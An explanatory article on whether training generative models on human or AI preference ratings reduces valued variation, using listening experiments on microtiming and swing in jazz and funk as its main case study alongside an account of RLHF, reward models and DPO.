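# Does optimizing for human preference ratings erase the variation people value?

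## Musical timing, variation in model outputs, and how preference training works

Preference optimization is a way of training generative models, the systems that produce text, speech, music or images. A rater compares two outputs and picks the better one, and over many thousands of these choices, training shifts the model towards the kind of output raters prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is now a standard part of building language models. It came to wide attention with the release of ChatGPT, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Models often give less varied answers after this kind of training. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to raters' preference for what is familiar. It is harder to establish whether anything valuable is lost along with the variety,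 because value is usually measured with more ratings.

Musicians have argued about a version of this problem for decades, and many hold that small irregularities of timing make a performance feel alive. *Microtiming Deviations and Swing Feel in Jazz* (Datseris, Ziereis et al., 2019) reports that many jazz musicians credit these irregularities with making the music swing. Yet listeners who don't know how the recordings differ often rate mechanically exact timing as high as the human original, or higher. Training a music generator on those ratings would not favor keeping the irregularities, and would favor removing them wherever listeners lean towards exact timing. Listeners would then lose something their ratings failed to register, unless the musicians are wrong and people only believe they value the irregularities.

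### A note played 15 milliseconds early

A microtiming deviation is the gap between when a musician plays a note and when an exact beat grid would place it, usually from a few milliseconds to about 50 ms. Senn, Kilchenmann and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expert Performance Microtiming on Listeners' Experience of Groove*, recorded a funk pattern at 100 beats per minute, where a beat lasts 600 ms and a sixteenth note 150 ms. At that tempo, a sixteenth note played 15 ms early is early by a tenth of its own length.

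Quantizing the recording moves every note onto the grid, so this note's deviation goes from −15 ms to 0. Researchers can also multiply all the deviations by one factor. A factor of 0.4 leaves the note 6 ms early, and a factor of 2 makes it 30 ms early. Datseris and colleagues also tried −1, which makes the note 15 ms late. This factor reverses the direction of every deviation but keeps its size.

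Quantizing removes less than the word suggests. In the jazz piano recordings of Datseris and colleagues, the choice of notes, their loudness and length, and even the pedalling stayed as the pianist had played them. The grid itself came from the pianist's average note positions, so the long-short lilt of swung eighth notes survived, and so did any steady habit of playing a little behind the beat. Only the fluctuation around those averages went. Across twelve pieces of very different tempo and complexity, that fluctuation had nearly the same spread, a standard deviation of about 18.5 ms, and Datseris and colleagues take this as a sign that it is probably human error and not something the pianist controlled. (That doesn't settle whether listeners like it. An accident can still sound good.)

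Timing is supposed to affect groove, the pleasurable urge to move with music. Because groove is an experience, researchers mostly measure it by asking listeners. Senn and colleagues had listeners respond to statements about wanting to tap a foot or nod along, enjoying the music, and being bothered by anything in it. Bechtold, Jerjen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Lucerne Groove Library* that many studies reduce groove to two scales, pleasure and the urge to move.

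### Two theories of what makes music groove

The view that deviations create groove goes back to Charles Keil. According to Butterfield's *The Power of Anacrusis*, Keil coined the term "engendered feeling" in 1966 for whatever jazz performers add beyond the notation to make the music swing. In *Participatory Discrepancies and the Power of Music*, Keil (1987) argued that players always differ slightly from one another in timing, pitch and tone, and that these "participatory discrepancies" draw the listener in. To be involving, he wrote, music "must be 'out of time' and 'out of tune'". His evidence came mainly from conversations with polka musicians and the rock-and-roll guitarist Bo Diddley, and from his own time on dance floors; for jazz, he referred back to his 1966 work. He knew the size of the discrepancies still had to be measured, and proposed wiring up fingers and drumsticks to do it.

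Senn and colleagues call the opposite view, that more precise timing creates a stronger groove, the exactitude hypothesis. Merker (2014) argues for it in *Groove or swing as distributed rhythmic consonance*. Moving exactly on a beat requires predicting when it will come. A regular pulse makes the next beat perfectly predictable, and notes that stray from the pulse blur the regularity that prediction depends on. Merker therefore considers it close to a contradiction to say that straying notes make people want to synchronize.

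Merker also argues that rhythms groove when notes fill the space between beats at exact subdivisions, including fifths as well as the halves and thirds of ordinary notation. If a beat lasts 500 ms, a note at 300 ms is 50 ms late for a player aiming at the halfway point, but it falls exactly three-fifths of the way through the beat. Some of what Keil hears as loose deviation could therefore be exact timing on a finer grid.

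The argument from prediction is good, but it covers only part of groove. Bechtold and colleagues describe a psychological model in which four processes contribute to the experience: pleasure, energetic arousal, interest in how the music unfolds in time, and the listener's sense of its regularity. Merker's reasoning concerns the last of these. A perfectly regular pulse could be easy to follow but dull. If so, a little looseness might strengthen groove by adding interest, while also weakening it by reducing regularity. Keil's side has a different weakness, since the musicians who report why a performance works know how it was made and hear its timing together with everything else the player did. Answering the question requires experiments that change only the timing. In Senn and colleagues' experiment, quantized and original timing scored equally high, which fits neither theory in its strong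 form.

### Variation within works, between outputs and between raters

Uneven timing is within-work variation, meaning variation inside a single performance, text or image. A story that mixes four-word sentences with forty-word ones also has this kind of variation.

Between-output variation is how much a model's outputs differ from one another. A music generator has little of it if it answers ten requests for a funk pattern with near-copies of the same bass line. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a language model that answers five identical requests for a coffee joke with the same joke each time. Each answer is fine on its own, so the problem is visible only when someone compares them.

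Variation between raters comes from differences among the people in the audience. Bechtold and colleagues cite several studies in which listeners' taste and familiarity with the music affected how strongly it made them want to move. Readers also differ. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two people judged the same 50 pairs of summaries and agreed on 60% of them, while random guessing would have produced agreement on about half.

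A model can keep one kind of variation and lose another. A generator that replayed the same drum performance for every request would preserve its microtiming deviations but have no variation between outputs. One that composed a new tune each time and then quantized it would vary between outputs but lose the microtiming. Even between outputs, wording and meaning can vary by different amounts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open family of language models from the institute Ai2. They found that after training, its answers to a given prompt stayed as varied in wording as before, or became more so, while their meanings converged. A listening test on quantized drums therefore can't show whether a chatbot has become repetitive, and a count of distinct phrases might miss the repetition too.

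### From a choice between two outputs to a trained model

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict its data. A language model then usually goes through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. RLHF is the next stage.

The developer gives the model a prompt $x$ and samples two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$. A rater picks one. Lambert's account of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the early pattern, puts the number of prompts at this stage at about 33,000. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to predict the picks. It takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model connects rewards to picks:

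$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ for prompt $x$. On the right, $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability ($e$ is the base of natural logarithms). Nothing else about the rewards affects the result. Equal rewards give 50%, a reward for $y_1$ that is 0.4 higher gives about 60%, and one that is 2 higher gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the picks that raters made.

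Between-rater variation can disappear at this step, before the generator is trained. Say that 60 of 100 listeners pick a quantized drum take over the human one. The quantized take's fitted score is then higher by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.4. Because each take gets a single score, this gap would be the same whether 60 people loved exact timing and 40 couldn't stand it, or all 100 were nearly indifferent with a slight lean toward it.

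The generator then trains against the reward model. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator in training, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ stands for the probabilities it gives to all possible outputs for prompt $x$. $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, first over outputs $y$ that the generator samples and then over prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the generator as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference model's:

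$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the new model's output probabilities match the reference model's. If the reference model spread its probability evenly over ten jokes and the new model tells only one of them, the divergence is $\ln 10$, about 2.3. The penalty is the divergence multiplied by a positive number $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, narrowing from ten jokes to one subtracts 0.23 from the reward. As Lambert explains, a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

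The reward term scores each output separately, so a model that tells the same joke five times earns full reward each time. Only the KL penalty preserves variation between outputs, and how much it preserves depends on $\beta$ and on the gaps between rewards. Raters can directly judge variation within a work, for example by favouring or marking down uneven timing when they compare two drum takes. But they can't tell from comparing two coffee jokes that the model tells one of them to everybody.

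Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on the stored comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues write out its loss, which is the Bradley–Terry fit with each reward $r(x,y)$ replaced by $\beta \ln\big[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$. Training therefore raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

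### Raters who are not people

The rater in these formulas need not be human. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard setup, in which human annotators choose between two answers. Some well-known datasets were built this way, including HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements from the AI company Anthropic that *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists among the standard resources. But the same survey also allows for rankings produced by an AI, and many current datasets consist of those.

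Price explains much of why developers use language models instead of people to compare responses. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents, including generating and judging the conversation. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a large language model scores each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. None of these scales measures whether the text is enjoyable to read.

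Olmo 3 departs even further from the textbook account of preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides its DPO data into 125,000 pairs that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged, 10,000 multi-turn pairs, and another 125,000 from delta learning, a technique in which developers deliberately match a response with a worse one so that the gap in quality is clear. *Olmo 3* (2025) also presents preference tuning as a way to improve the model's reasoning, whereas earlier work had mainly used it to match human values and preferences.

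Banerjee and colleagues tested how well their model judge stood in for people by comparing it with two human annotators, both co-authors of the paper. On helpfulness, the humans agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with each human (78% and 66%) more often than the humans agreed with each other. These results are somewhat reassuring, but with 50 comparisons per task, the margin of error is more than ten percentage points either way. Agreement rates are also little help in identifying which kinds of response the judge favors when it disagrees with people. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human and model judges had substantially different patterns of preference for long answers with citations, and that the models in some cases relied on superficial features such as length.

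Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. Bias is the bigger concern for variation. Careless raters make errors in all directions, which partly cancel, but a single judge model that slightly favors conventional prose will do so across the whole dataset. If a generator's outputs become less varied after training on such data, the change may reflect a bias in GPT-4.1 that human listeners or readers don't share.

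## Listening tests that compare quantized and human timing

Since about 2010, music psychologists have run experiments in which they change only the timing of a passage and ask people to rate the result. Listeners preferred exact timing to uneven timing in three of these experiments, and in a fourth they rated a quantized performance and the human original equally. Some of the uneven timing was unlike anything a drummer would play, so how much these results count against the musicians depends on what the researchers changed.

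### Noticing a 30-millisecond difference

Butterfield (2010) questioned whether listeners even notice deviations this small. He took jazz recordings of bass and drums and shifted one instrument against the other by 10, 20 or 30 ms, so that the bass led in some versions and the drums in others. *Microtiming in Swing and Funk affects the body movement behavior* (Kilchenmann and Senn, 2015) reports that listeners did barely better than chance when asked which instrument was ahead. Butterfield concluded that most people can't consistently identify discrepancies of 30 ms or less. Deviations in real performances are about that size, so he saw little support for Keil's theory.

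People detect timing shifts much better under easier conditions. *Rhythmic Density Affects Listeners' Emotional Response to Microtiming* (Senn, Bullerjahn and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment by Friberg and Sundberg that used a series of evenly spaced tones. When the tones came less than 240 ms apart, listeners could notice a shift of about 6 ms. In slower series the threshold was about 2.5% of the gap, or 12.5 ms for tones half a second apart. Music gives listeners far more to follow than a series of tones, and Butterfield's question was also a hard one. Someone may sense that a performance is loose without being able to name the instrument that came in early. Listeners who fail his test may therefore still have a preference, and experiments that collect ratings are a better way to find out.

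### Deviations that researchers programmed

Frühauf, Kopiez and Platz (2013), in *Music on the timing grid*, used a very simple rock beat at 120 beats per minute, with eighth notes on the hi-hat, the bass drum on the downbeats and the snare on the backbeats. They moved either every snare stroke or every bass drum stroke 15 or 25 ms early or late and left everything else on the grid. According to Senn and colleagues, listeners rated each version on five scales: timing execution, the performance in general, how much it animated them, how much they liked it and its overall aesthetic quality. The groove score combined all five.

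The exact version scored highest. Scores fell as the displacement grew, more for early strokes than for late ones and more for the snare than for the bass drum. One of the five scales, execution of timing, favors the exact version because a perfectly regular beat is unlikely to score below an irregular one, but the scales for liking and aesthetic quality don't have this bias.

Davies, Gouyon and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Microtiming Deviations on the Perception of Groove*, tested timing closer to that of real playing. They synthesized typical jazz, funk and samba rhythms and added the timing deviations characteristic of each style, at strengths from zero to about twice the natural level. They also mixed the styles, for example by giving a funk rhythm samba timing. Untrained listeners and experts rated the results for groove, liking, naturalness and speed.

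Adding timing deviations lowered ratings for groove, liking and even naturalness. The only exception was a simple jazz shuffle, a pattern of alternating short and long notes. The naturalness result is odd because the deviations, unlike the quantized timing, imitated the habits of human players. Perhaps uneven timing sounds wrong when the rest of a rhythm is plainly synthetic. If so, the finding would apply to synthesized rhythms and not to recordings of people.

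### Scaling a real performance up and down

Senn and colleagues took the timing deviations for their 2016 experiment from a real duo. A professional bassist and drummer improvised together in funk and in swing, with a metronome click in their headphones. The players marked the passages they thought grooved best, and the researchers chose 20 seconds of each style from these.

They then multiplied all the deviations by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.2. In one of the tighter versions, with a factor of 0.4, the note played 15 ms early comes 6 ms early, and a note played 10 ms late comes 4 ms late. In the loosest version, with a factor of 2, the same notes come 30 ms early and 20 ms late. The performance keeps its pattern of early and late notes at every factor except 0, which quantizes it fully.

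The grid for the swing clip kept the long-short pattern of eighth notes, as in the piano recordings of Datseris and colleagues. Kilchenmann and Senn give the players' average ratio of long to short eighths as 2.66 to 1. At 150 beats per minute, a beat lasts 400 ms, so this ratio puts the second eighth note about 291 ms into the beat instead of at 200 ms, and quantizing preserved this 91 ms delay.

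The 79 experts were training to be professional musicians or music teachers, and the 81 non-experts were students of other subjects. Each person heard all twelve versions of either the funk or the swing music (the original appeared twice). The researchers told them the experiment was about music perception and didn't mention timing. Their answers after each clip gave five-point scores for the urge to move, enjoyment and irritation.

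Versions ranging from full quantization to timing deviations 20% larger than the original did not differ reliably from one another on any of these scores. Ratings started to drop when the deviations were 40% larger and were worst when they were doubled. Doubling them raised irritation by almost a full standard deviation compared with the version at 40% of the original deviations. Listeners in this experiment therefore responded to exaggerated timing deviations, but not much to their removal.

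Senn and colleagues also fitted a parabola to each set of ratings. All the parabolas put the best groove at deviations about 60% smaller than the original, where the example note is 6 ms early. This peak is no reason to prefer slightly loose timing to exact timing, because a parabola has to peak somewhere and the curve is nearly flat between the peak and the quantized clip. For the urge to move, the fitted equation gives about 2.98 points out of 5 at the peak, 2.96 for the quantized clip, 2.89 for the original and 2.43 for the doubled version.

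The swing performance was much looser than the funk, with a typical deviation of 27 ms compared with 16 ms. Yet in both styles, ratings held up until the deviations reached their original size and declined not far beyond it. The two players seem to have played about as loosely as they could without lowering the ratings. This might reflect a shared sense of what suits each style, but Senn and colleagues found a simpler explanation in their 2017 reanalysis. Responses to the two styles were similar once they measured the deviations relative to the average gap between notes. The funk pattern is busier, so a given number of milliseconds takes up more of each gap.

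### One late drum, or one late player

Frühauf's listeners gave lower ratings to uneven drums, while listeners to the duo didn't mind the original timing. The size of the deviations can't explain this, because the drums deviated less than the duo did. Senn and colleagues calculated a typical deviation across all the notes in each clip, as a share of the beat. It was 2.0% for Frühauf's largest displacement, 2.6% for the original funk performance and 6.8% for the original swing.

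The arrangement of the deviations is a more likely explanation. In the performed clips, almost every note strays slightly from the grid. In Frühauf's clips, most of the beat is exactly on the grid, so a snare that is always 25 ms off stands out.

Senn and colleagues followed this up in 2017 with 160 listeners, starting from the quantized funk and swing clips. In one series they shifted only the snare drum, by 8, 16 or 24 ms in either direction, and in the other they shifted the whole bass part against the drums by the same amounts. Shifting the snare reduced listeners' urge to move and their enjoyment, and increased their irritation. These effects were very small. Even at 24 ms, the fitted curve for irritation rises by only about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Shifting the bass had no measurable effect, which fits with Butterfield's finding that listeners can't tell which of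 the two instruments is ahead.

Their explanation is based on the distance between players. Sound takes 2.9 ms to travel a metre, so the sounds of two players who stand apart never reach a listener in perfect synchrony. A bass that lags by 24 ms is equivalent to a bassist about eight metres further away, and people may hear it that way. The snare and hi-hat belong to one drummer's kit, so a gap between them sounds like bad playing. Matsushita and Nomura did find that ratings fell when they shifted a bass against drums by up to 62.5 ms, but the largest shift corresponds to more than 21 metres, an unusual distance for a duo. The explanation came after the results, and none of these experiments varied where the instruments seemed to be.

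The estimated effects of moving the bass on the urge to move and on enjoyment are in the same direction as those of moving the snare, but about half as large. They are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though a larger experiment could find that moving the bass also lowers ratings slightly.

Senn and colleagues also found that a fixed snare displacement irritated expert listeners more than the flexible deviations of the original performance. This makes Frühauf's result weaker evidence about human timing. His result shows that people dislike a constant error in one part of an otherwise perfect beat, and no theory of groove predicts that they would like it. Some of the same doubt applies to the result from Davies and colleagues, although they modelled their deviations on real styles.

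### A pianist's deviations, removed and reversed

This objection doesn't apply to the jazz experiment by Datseris and colleagues, because its deviations came from a professional pianist playing twelve standards, among them "Blue Monk" and "So What". The quantized versions still got higher ratings. Online listeners heard 60 seconds of each piece in one of four versions: original, quantized, exaggerated (with every deviation doubled) or inverted (with every deviation reversed). They heard only one version of each piece, so they couldn't compare two timings of the same tune, and they couldn't go back to change an answer. For each piece they answered three questions on a four-point scale: whether it swung, whether it sounded natural and whether the pianist had played it correctly.

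The table gives odds ratios comparing each altered version with the original. A value above 1 means the altered version was more likely than the original to get higher ratings, and a value below 1 means it was less likely. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Swing | Naturalness | Technical correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 1.65 (1.03–2.65) | 0.98 (0.61–1.57) | 1.27 (0.80–2.04) |
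| Inverted | 0.75 (0.47–1.19) | 0.64 (0.40–1.02) | 0.49 (0.31–0.79) |
| Exaggerated | 0.23 (0.14–0.36) | 0.27 (0.17–0.43) | 0.08 (0.05–0.13) |

An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. Suppose half of the listeners give the original of some piece one of the top two swing ratings, so the odds are 1 to 1. The odds would then be 1.65 to 1 for the quantized version, or about 62% of listeners, and 0.23 to 1 for the exaggerated version, or about 19%. Doubling the deviations therefore lowered swing ratings sharply, while removing the deviations raised them modestly. The interval for the quantized version's odds ratio starts at 1.03, so the gain could be close to zero.

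These listeners, nearly all of them musicians, found the quantized piano as natural as the original (see the naturalness column). This result is relevant to the belief among musicians that irregular timing makes a performance feel alive.

Quantizing removes both the irregularity in the timing and the pianist's choices about which notes to play early or late. The inverted versions help separate these effects because they keep the amount of irregularity the same and reverse only the choices. If swing depended on the placement of individual notes, turning early notes into late ones and late notes into early ones should have lowered the swing ratings, but it made no clear difference for ten of the twelve pieces. The exceptions were "Jordu" and "Yardbird Suite". A randomly chosen rating of the inverted "Jordu" is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the original only 32% of the time, counting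 each tie as half. The figure for "Yardbird Suite" is 34%.

This is decent evidence that most of the pianist's deviations weren't expressive choices, but inverting them changes the rhythm less than one might expect, because neighbouring notes tended to stray in the same direction. If two successive notes are 15 ms and 12 ms early, the interval between them is 3 ms longer than the grid's, and inversion makes it 3 ms shorter, which nobody is likely to hear. Inversion alters the rhythm noticeably only when one note is early and the next is late. If the notes are 15 ms early and 12 ms late, the interval goes from 27 ms too long to 27 ms too short. Datseris and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between successive deviations and concluded that such reversals were rare.

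Inversion, then, mostly changed whether the piano played slightly ahead of the bass and drums or slightly behind them, and the 2017 experiment suggests that listeners hardly mind small shifts between players. Listeners did rate the inverted versions as less correctly played, and the interval for swing is consistent with either a real loss or no loss. So the inversion experiment counts against the idea that the direction of each deviation is crucial to swing, but it doesn't show that rearranging a performer's timing in other ways would be harmless.

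Leaving aside Frühauf's displaced drums, the results of this experiment and the 2016 one both fit a slight, hard-to-detect preference for exact timing, but not a strong preference for the human original. One team reports that listeners preferred the quantized versions. Senn and colleagues report that listeners rated the two equally, but their fitted curves also put the quantized clips above the original, by less than a tenth of a point on each five-point score.

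### Trained and untrained listeners

Experts are more sensitive to timing than non-experts. In the 2016 experiment, experts were irritated when deviations were 40% larger than the original, while non-experts reacted only at 80%. For the note played 15 ms early, that means 21 ms early for experts and 27 ms for non-experts. Senn and colleagues suggest that if microtiming does help groove, the benefit may be "a treat for the musical elite".

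The ratings don't show that experts enjoy timing deviations. In one study, experts' irritation didn't differ reliably between the quantized and the original timing, but they disliked exaggerated timing more than other listeners did. Davies and colleagues found that experts' ratings fell more than other listeners' did when the deviations were present. Frühauf found no effect of expertise.

About two-thirds of the 160 listeners in the jazz study played jazz, as professionals, semi-professionals or amateurs, and the researchers excluded non-musicians who didn't care for jazz. These listeners should be among the people most able to hear what the deviations contribute, so their ratings are the hardest evidence for Keil's side to explain. The professionals gave lower swing ratings to every version, but they still ranked the quantized versions highest and the exaggerated ones lowest. The odds ratio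 of 1.65 strictly applies to musicians from outside jazz, the reference group in the statistical model. Adding the model's adjustment for professional jazz musicians raises it to about 1.8, a difference well within the margin of error.

In *Living Off-Grid*, Alton, Hershon and Nandhra (2025) played people quantized and unquantized versions of hip-hop tracks. As musicians would predict, musicians preferred rhythms slightly off the beat, and non-musicians preferred full quantization. Hip-hop may differ from jazz in this respect, since some of its producers cultivate an off-grid feel. But one study from Durham University is weak evidence when the jazz professionals had the opposite preference.

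The non-experts' results may matter more than the experts' to anyone who collects ratings to train a music generator. In the 2016 experiment, non-experts' irritation didn't change reliably between full quantization and timing deviations 60% larger than the original, so their ratings carry little information about timing in that range.

### What a rating of a short clip can miss

Listeners in all these experiments gave their judgements right after a short excerpt. The jazz listeners heard a minute of each piece, once. The funk and swing listeners heard the same 20 seconds twelve times with small changes, which is closer to a hearing test than to ordinary listening. None of the experiments tested whether small irregularities keep a recording fresh or become irritating when people return to it over a longer period.

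A swing or groove rating is also narrower than a judgement of how good the music is. Someone can value a performance because it is surprising or moving, or because a particular person is playing, and be right to do so even if an edited version swings a little more. The objection has most force against the jazz study, where the questions covered only swing, naturalness and correctness. It has less against the others. Davies asked about liking and Frühauf about aesthetic quality, and Senn's enjoyment score drew on whether the music sounded fresh or boring and whether listeners wanted to know how it continued. Exact timing lost on none of these. (Ratings of the urge to move did agree only weakly with how much the same listeners moved their heads, which is a separate reason for caution.)

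Timing may also matter too little, compared with the rest of the music, for short tests to detect its benefits. In *Groove in drum patterns*, Senn, Kilchenmann and colleagues (2018) reconstructed 248 drum patterns from well-known recordings, keeping the original drummers' timing, and collected ratings from 665 people. Microtiming deviations had no measurable effect on groove. Busyness and syncopation each explained about 1% of the variation in ratings, and whether listeners thought a pattern belonged to a style they liked explained about 12%. The researchers didn't alter the patterns, so this is only a correlation, and drummers who play loosely may differ from tight ones in many other ways. Still, if deviations were vital to groove, we would expect to see some effect across 248 patterns by admired drummers.

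The quantized jazz recordings kept the pianist's phrasing, dynamics and average swing ratio, so listeners were choosing between two expressive performances, one of which had steadier timing. The results are therefore not evidence that listeners prefer mechanical music in general, such as the output of a generator that flattens loudness and swing along with timing.

The recording method may also have favoured the quantized versions. The pianist played over bass and drum tracks that the researchers had already quantized, so the original piano timing deviated from a perfectly steady backing, and quantizing the piano made it match. In a live trio, the drummer and bassist would respond to the pianist, and the deviations of all three would be related. Several listeners commented that this interaction is important to swing. Datseris and colleagues accept that their result may not apply to musicians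 playing together, but they point out that recording a soloist over a finished backing track is very common in the music industry.

The experiment was also a poor test of laid-back playing, in which a musician deliberately plays behind the beat. Quantizing preserved any steady lag, and the pianist didn't play that way in any case, since his average position was never more than about 10 ms from the click. Theo Geisel, one of the researchers, later returned to the question. Scientific American's *What That Jazz Beat Tells Us about Hearing and The Brain* describes how his team prepared versions of jazz tunes in which the soloist came in slightly late on the downbeats only.

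## Listening tests in which some deviation is preferred

An experiment that Geisel's team published in 2022 is the clearest evidence so far that a timing deviation can improve a performance. In it, jazz musicians gave much higher swing ratings when the soloist's downbeats came about 30 ms late than when every note was on the grid. In a few other experiments, listeners also preferred some unevenness or found it more expressive. But these studies tested very different deviations, and some never compared the uneven version with an exact one.

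### Soloists who come in late on the beat

Musicians call the long first eighth note of a swung beat the downbeat and the short second one the offbeat. In *Downbeat delays are a key component of the swing feel in jazz*, Nelias, Sturm and colleagues made two altered versions of quantized piano solos over bass and drums. They delayed all of the soloist's notes equally in one version, and only the downbeats in the other, where the soloist's offbeats coincided with the rhythm section's.

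Delaying the downbeats alone would have shortened the soloist's long notes, and the ratio of long to short notes itself affects swing. So the researchers kept the soloist's ratio unchanged and moved the offbeats of the bass and drums later to line up with the soloist's. In one tune at 140 beats per minute, the soloist's ratio stayed at 1.6 to 1 while the rhythm section's rose to 2.36 to 1. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of the late downbeats from that of the rhythm section's higher ratio.

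The 37 professional and semiprofessional jazz musicians in the analysis could compare all three versions of a piece before rating how much each one swung. They gave the version with late downbeats one of the top two ratings (out of four) 60% of the time, compared with 26% and 35% for the other two. The odds ratio against the quantized version was 7.5 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 17.5). The Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization's *What is This Thing Called Swing?* presents this as a judgement of swing becoming 7.5 times more likely, but that confuses odds with probabilities, since the share of high ratings only roughly doubled.

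That is still a large effect, well above the odds ratio of 1.65 that Datseris and colleagues found for quantized timing, although their listeners couldn't compare versions. Delaying all of the soloist's notes made no reliable difference to swing (odds ratio 1.3, interval 0.7 to 2.5). Moving a whole bass part had also made no reliable difference in the 2017 experiment by Senn and colleagues. The musicians seem to have liked hearing the soloist and rhythm section alternate between being apart on the beat and together after it. Late downbeats also raised groove ratings, but by less.

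The researchers measured more than 450 solos in the Weimar Jazz Database, a collection of transcribed recordings, and found that soloists do tend to play downbeats late. At tempos below 200 beats per minute, a soloist's average delay is usually larger than its standard deviation, so it is a consistent habit, not just random variation. The delay shrinks to under 20 ms in fast pieces and is small in solos with nearly even eighth notes.

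The preference depended on the rest of the rhythm. In a fourth tune, "Serenade to a Cuckoo", late downbeats made little difference in the first test. The edit had raised the rhythm section's swing ratio to about 2.9 to 1, close to a dotted rhythm, and several participants commented on it. The researchers lowered the soloist's ratio from 1.9 to 1.6 and repeated the test with 30 musicians, who preferred the late downbeats, as in the other tunes. The high ratio is a reasonable explanation for the first result, but the headline figure comes only from the three tunes where the manipulation worked the first time.

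Nelias and colleagues also left amateurs and non-jazz musicians out of the analysis. Fewer than half of them could hear differences between all the versions, and there were too few to analyse separately, although some did prefer the late downbeats. According to the institute's *The secret of swing*, even the professionals, who noticed "a pleasant friction" between soloist and rhythm section, were amazed that they couldn't identify what caused it. If a developer collected ratings from the general public, late downbeats would probably have little effect on them.

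None of the three versions had the pianist's own timing, because the researchers quantized everything first. They had concluded from an earlier study that random fluctuations don't help swing. They found that adding one regular deviation improves on exact timing, but they didn't test whether a real performance, with both habitual and accidental deviations, would also beat the exact version.

### Errors that drift and errors that jump

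Music software often includes a "humanizing" function, which shifts notes slightly off the grid so that a programmed part sounds less mechanical. Hennig, Fleischmann and colleagues (2011), in *The Nature and Perception of Fluctuations in Human Musical Rhythms*, found that widely used programs choose each shift at random, independently of the others, a pattern engineers call white noise.

Hennig and colleagues recorded amateurs and professionals drumming, tapping and making short vocal sounds to a metronome. In everyone who could keep up with the clicks, the timing errors were correlated. A late note tended to have other late notes around it, and the influence of one error lasted for tens of seconds. Players drifted a little behind the click, then gradually ahead of it. The researchers found no such pattern among people who kept losing the beat and starting again.

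The difference matters because listeners can follow the gaps between notes as well as each note's distance from a click they can't hear. If the clicks are $T$ apart and note $n$ deviates by $d_n$, the gap before that note is

$$I_n = T + d_n - d_{n-1}$$

Suppose four notes deviate by +12, −14, +9 and −11 ms. The three gaps between them are then wrong by 26, 23 and 20 ms. Deviations of the same size but all in one direction, +12, +14, +9 and +11 ms, make the gaps wrong by only 2, 5 and 2 ms. In general, if the deviations have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correlation between neighbouring deviations is $\rho$, the errors in the gaps have a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With $\sigma$ at 15 ms, that is about 21 ms for independent deviations and 15 ms for a correlation of 0.5, which is roughly what Datseris and colleagues found in their pianist.

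For the listening test, the researchers had a pop song produced and humanized it in two versions, one with independent timing errors and one with correlated ones. They used a standard deviation of 15 ms in both and left the vocals unchanged. Thirty-nine members of choirs in Göttingen heard six pairs of clips, each about 30 seconds long. The singers preferred the correlated version 64% of the time, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and judged it more precise 79% of the time.

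Hennig and colleagues conclude that listeners prefer the type of fluctuation that people naturally produce. This is correct for the two versions they compared, but both were uneven. The singers never chose between correlated errors and exact timing, so the experiment can't show that they would miss the errors if an editor removed them. Judging by their answers about precision, the singers may simply have picked the version that sounded more accurate, which would fit the exactitude hypothesis quite well.

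The correlations also may not need to reach far back. *Origins of 1/f noise in human music performance from short-range autocorrelations* (Colley and Dean, 2019) uses simulations and statistical models to show that such fluctuations can arise when each note depends on only a few recent ones, in ways tied to the rhythm. The choir result doesn't depend on how far back the correlations reach, because correlation between neighbouring notes is enough to make the gaps more even.

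As with the late downbeats, laypeople often can't detect any difference between the two versions of the song, according to the Max Planck Society's *Colouring musical rhythms with coloured noise*.

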